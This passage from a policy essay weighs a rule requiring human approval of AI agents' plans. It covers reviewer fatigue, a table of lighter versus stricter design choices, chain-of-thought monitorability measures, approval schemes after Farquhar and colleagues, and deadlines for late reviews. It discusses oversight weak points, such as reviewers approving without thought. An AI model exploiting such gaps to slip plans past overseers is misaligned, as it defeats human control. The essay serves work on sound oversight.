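Opponents can reply that the rule might sacrifice a great deal, because the most valuable plans may be ones that experts would not have thought of, as with Move 37. They can add that it might still let harm through, because readability doesn't guarantee that anyone notices or fixes a problem, as the cases of Earnest's scorecard and JPMorgan's spreadsheets show. A reviewer who has to approve 200 plans a day will probably start approving them without much thought.

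The rule seems easier to justify when a plan is new and hard to reverse, and mistakes would be serious. For frequent, low-stakes and reversible actions, it would mostly use up reviewers' time. A drafter could therefore limit the rule to serious decisions, but would still have many choices to make.

| Choice | Lighter version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Actions above a set cost, or that nobody can undo | Every plan at companies above a computing threshold, including internal use |
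| Who must be able to follow the plan | A specialist with help from AI | The overseer, without AI help |
| How much one approval covers | The whole plan | One step that the reviewer can evaluate accurately |
| If the agent needs to depart from the plan | It records the change for later review | It stops and asks again |
| Who chooses and pays outside reviewers | The developer | A public body funded by a levy |
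| If the review runs late | The plan goes ahead | The plan waits |
| If a company breaks the rule | It corrects the system | It faces suspension or a fine |

A drafter would also have to define what it means to follow a plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures AI reasoning by its legibility, meaning whether a person can read and follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it includes everything the model needed to reach its output. A plan could meet both standards and still be bad, so the rule would also need a test of reviewers' judgment, perhaps one that slips known bad plans into their work.

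Whether an overseer should rely on AI to help her approve an agent's steps is probably the hardest choice. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to give approval. She could approve only steps that she could use to finish the job herself, which is among the safest options but the most restrictive. She could instead judge how useful a step would be if the agent continued, which they expect to be the right approach in many cases. Relying on a research team or a prediction market would allow more ambitious plans, but she would have to be sure that the people involved shared her goals. The same problem would arise if she relied on another AI system.

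The rule for late reviews could matter as much as the review standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require a government centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could proceed if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind them only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to keep up. AI agents could produce plans far faster than developers release models. If the law made those plans wait for approval, a shortage of reviewers would delay useful work, so funding for reviewers would have to grow with the number of plans.
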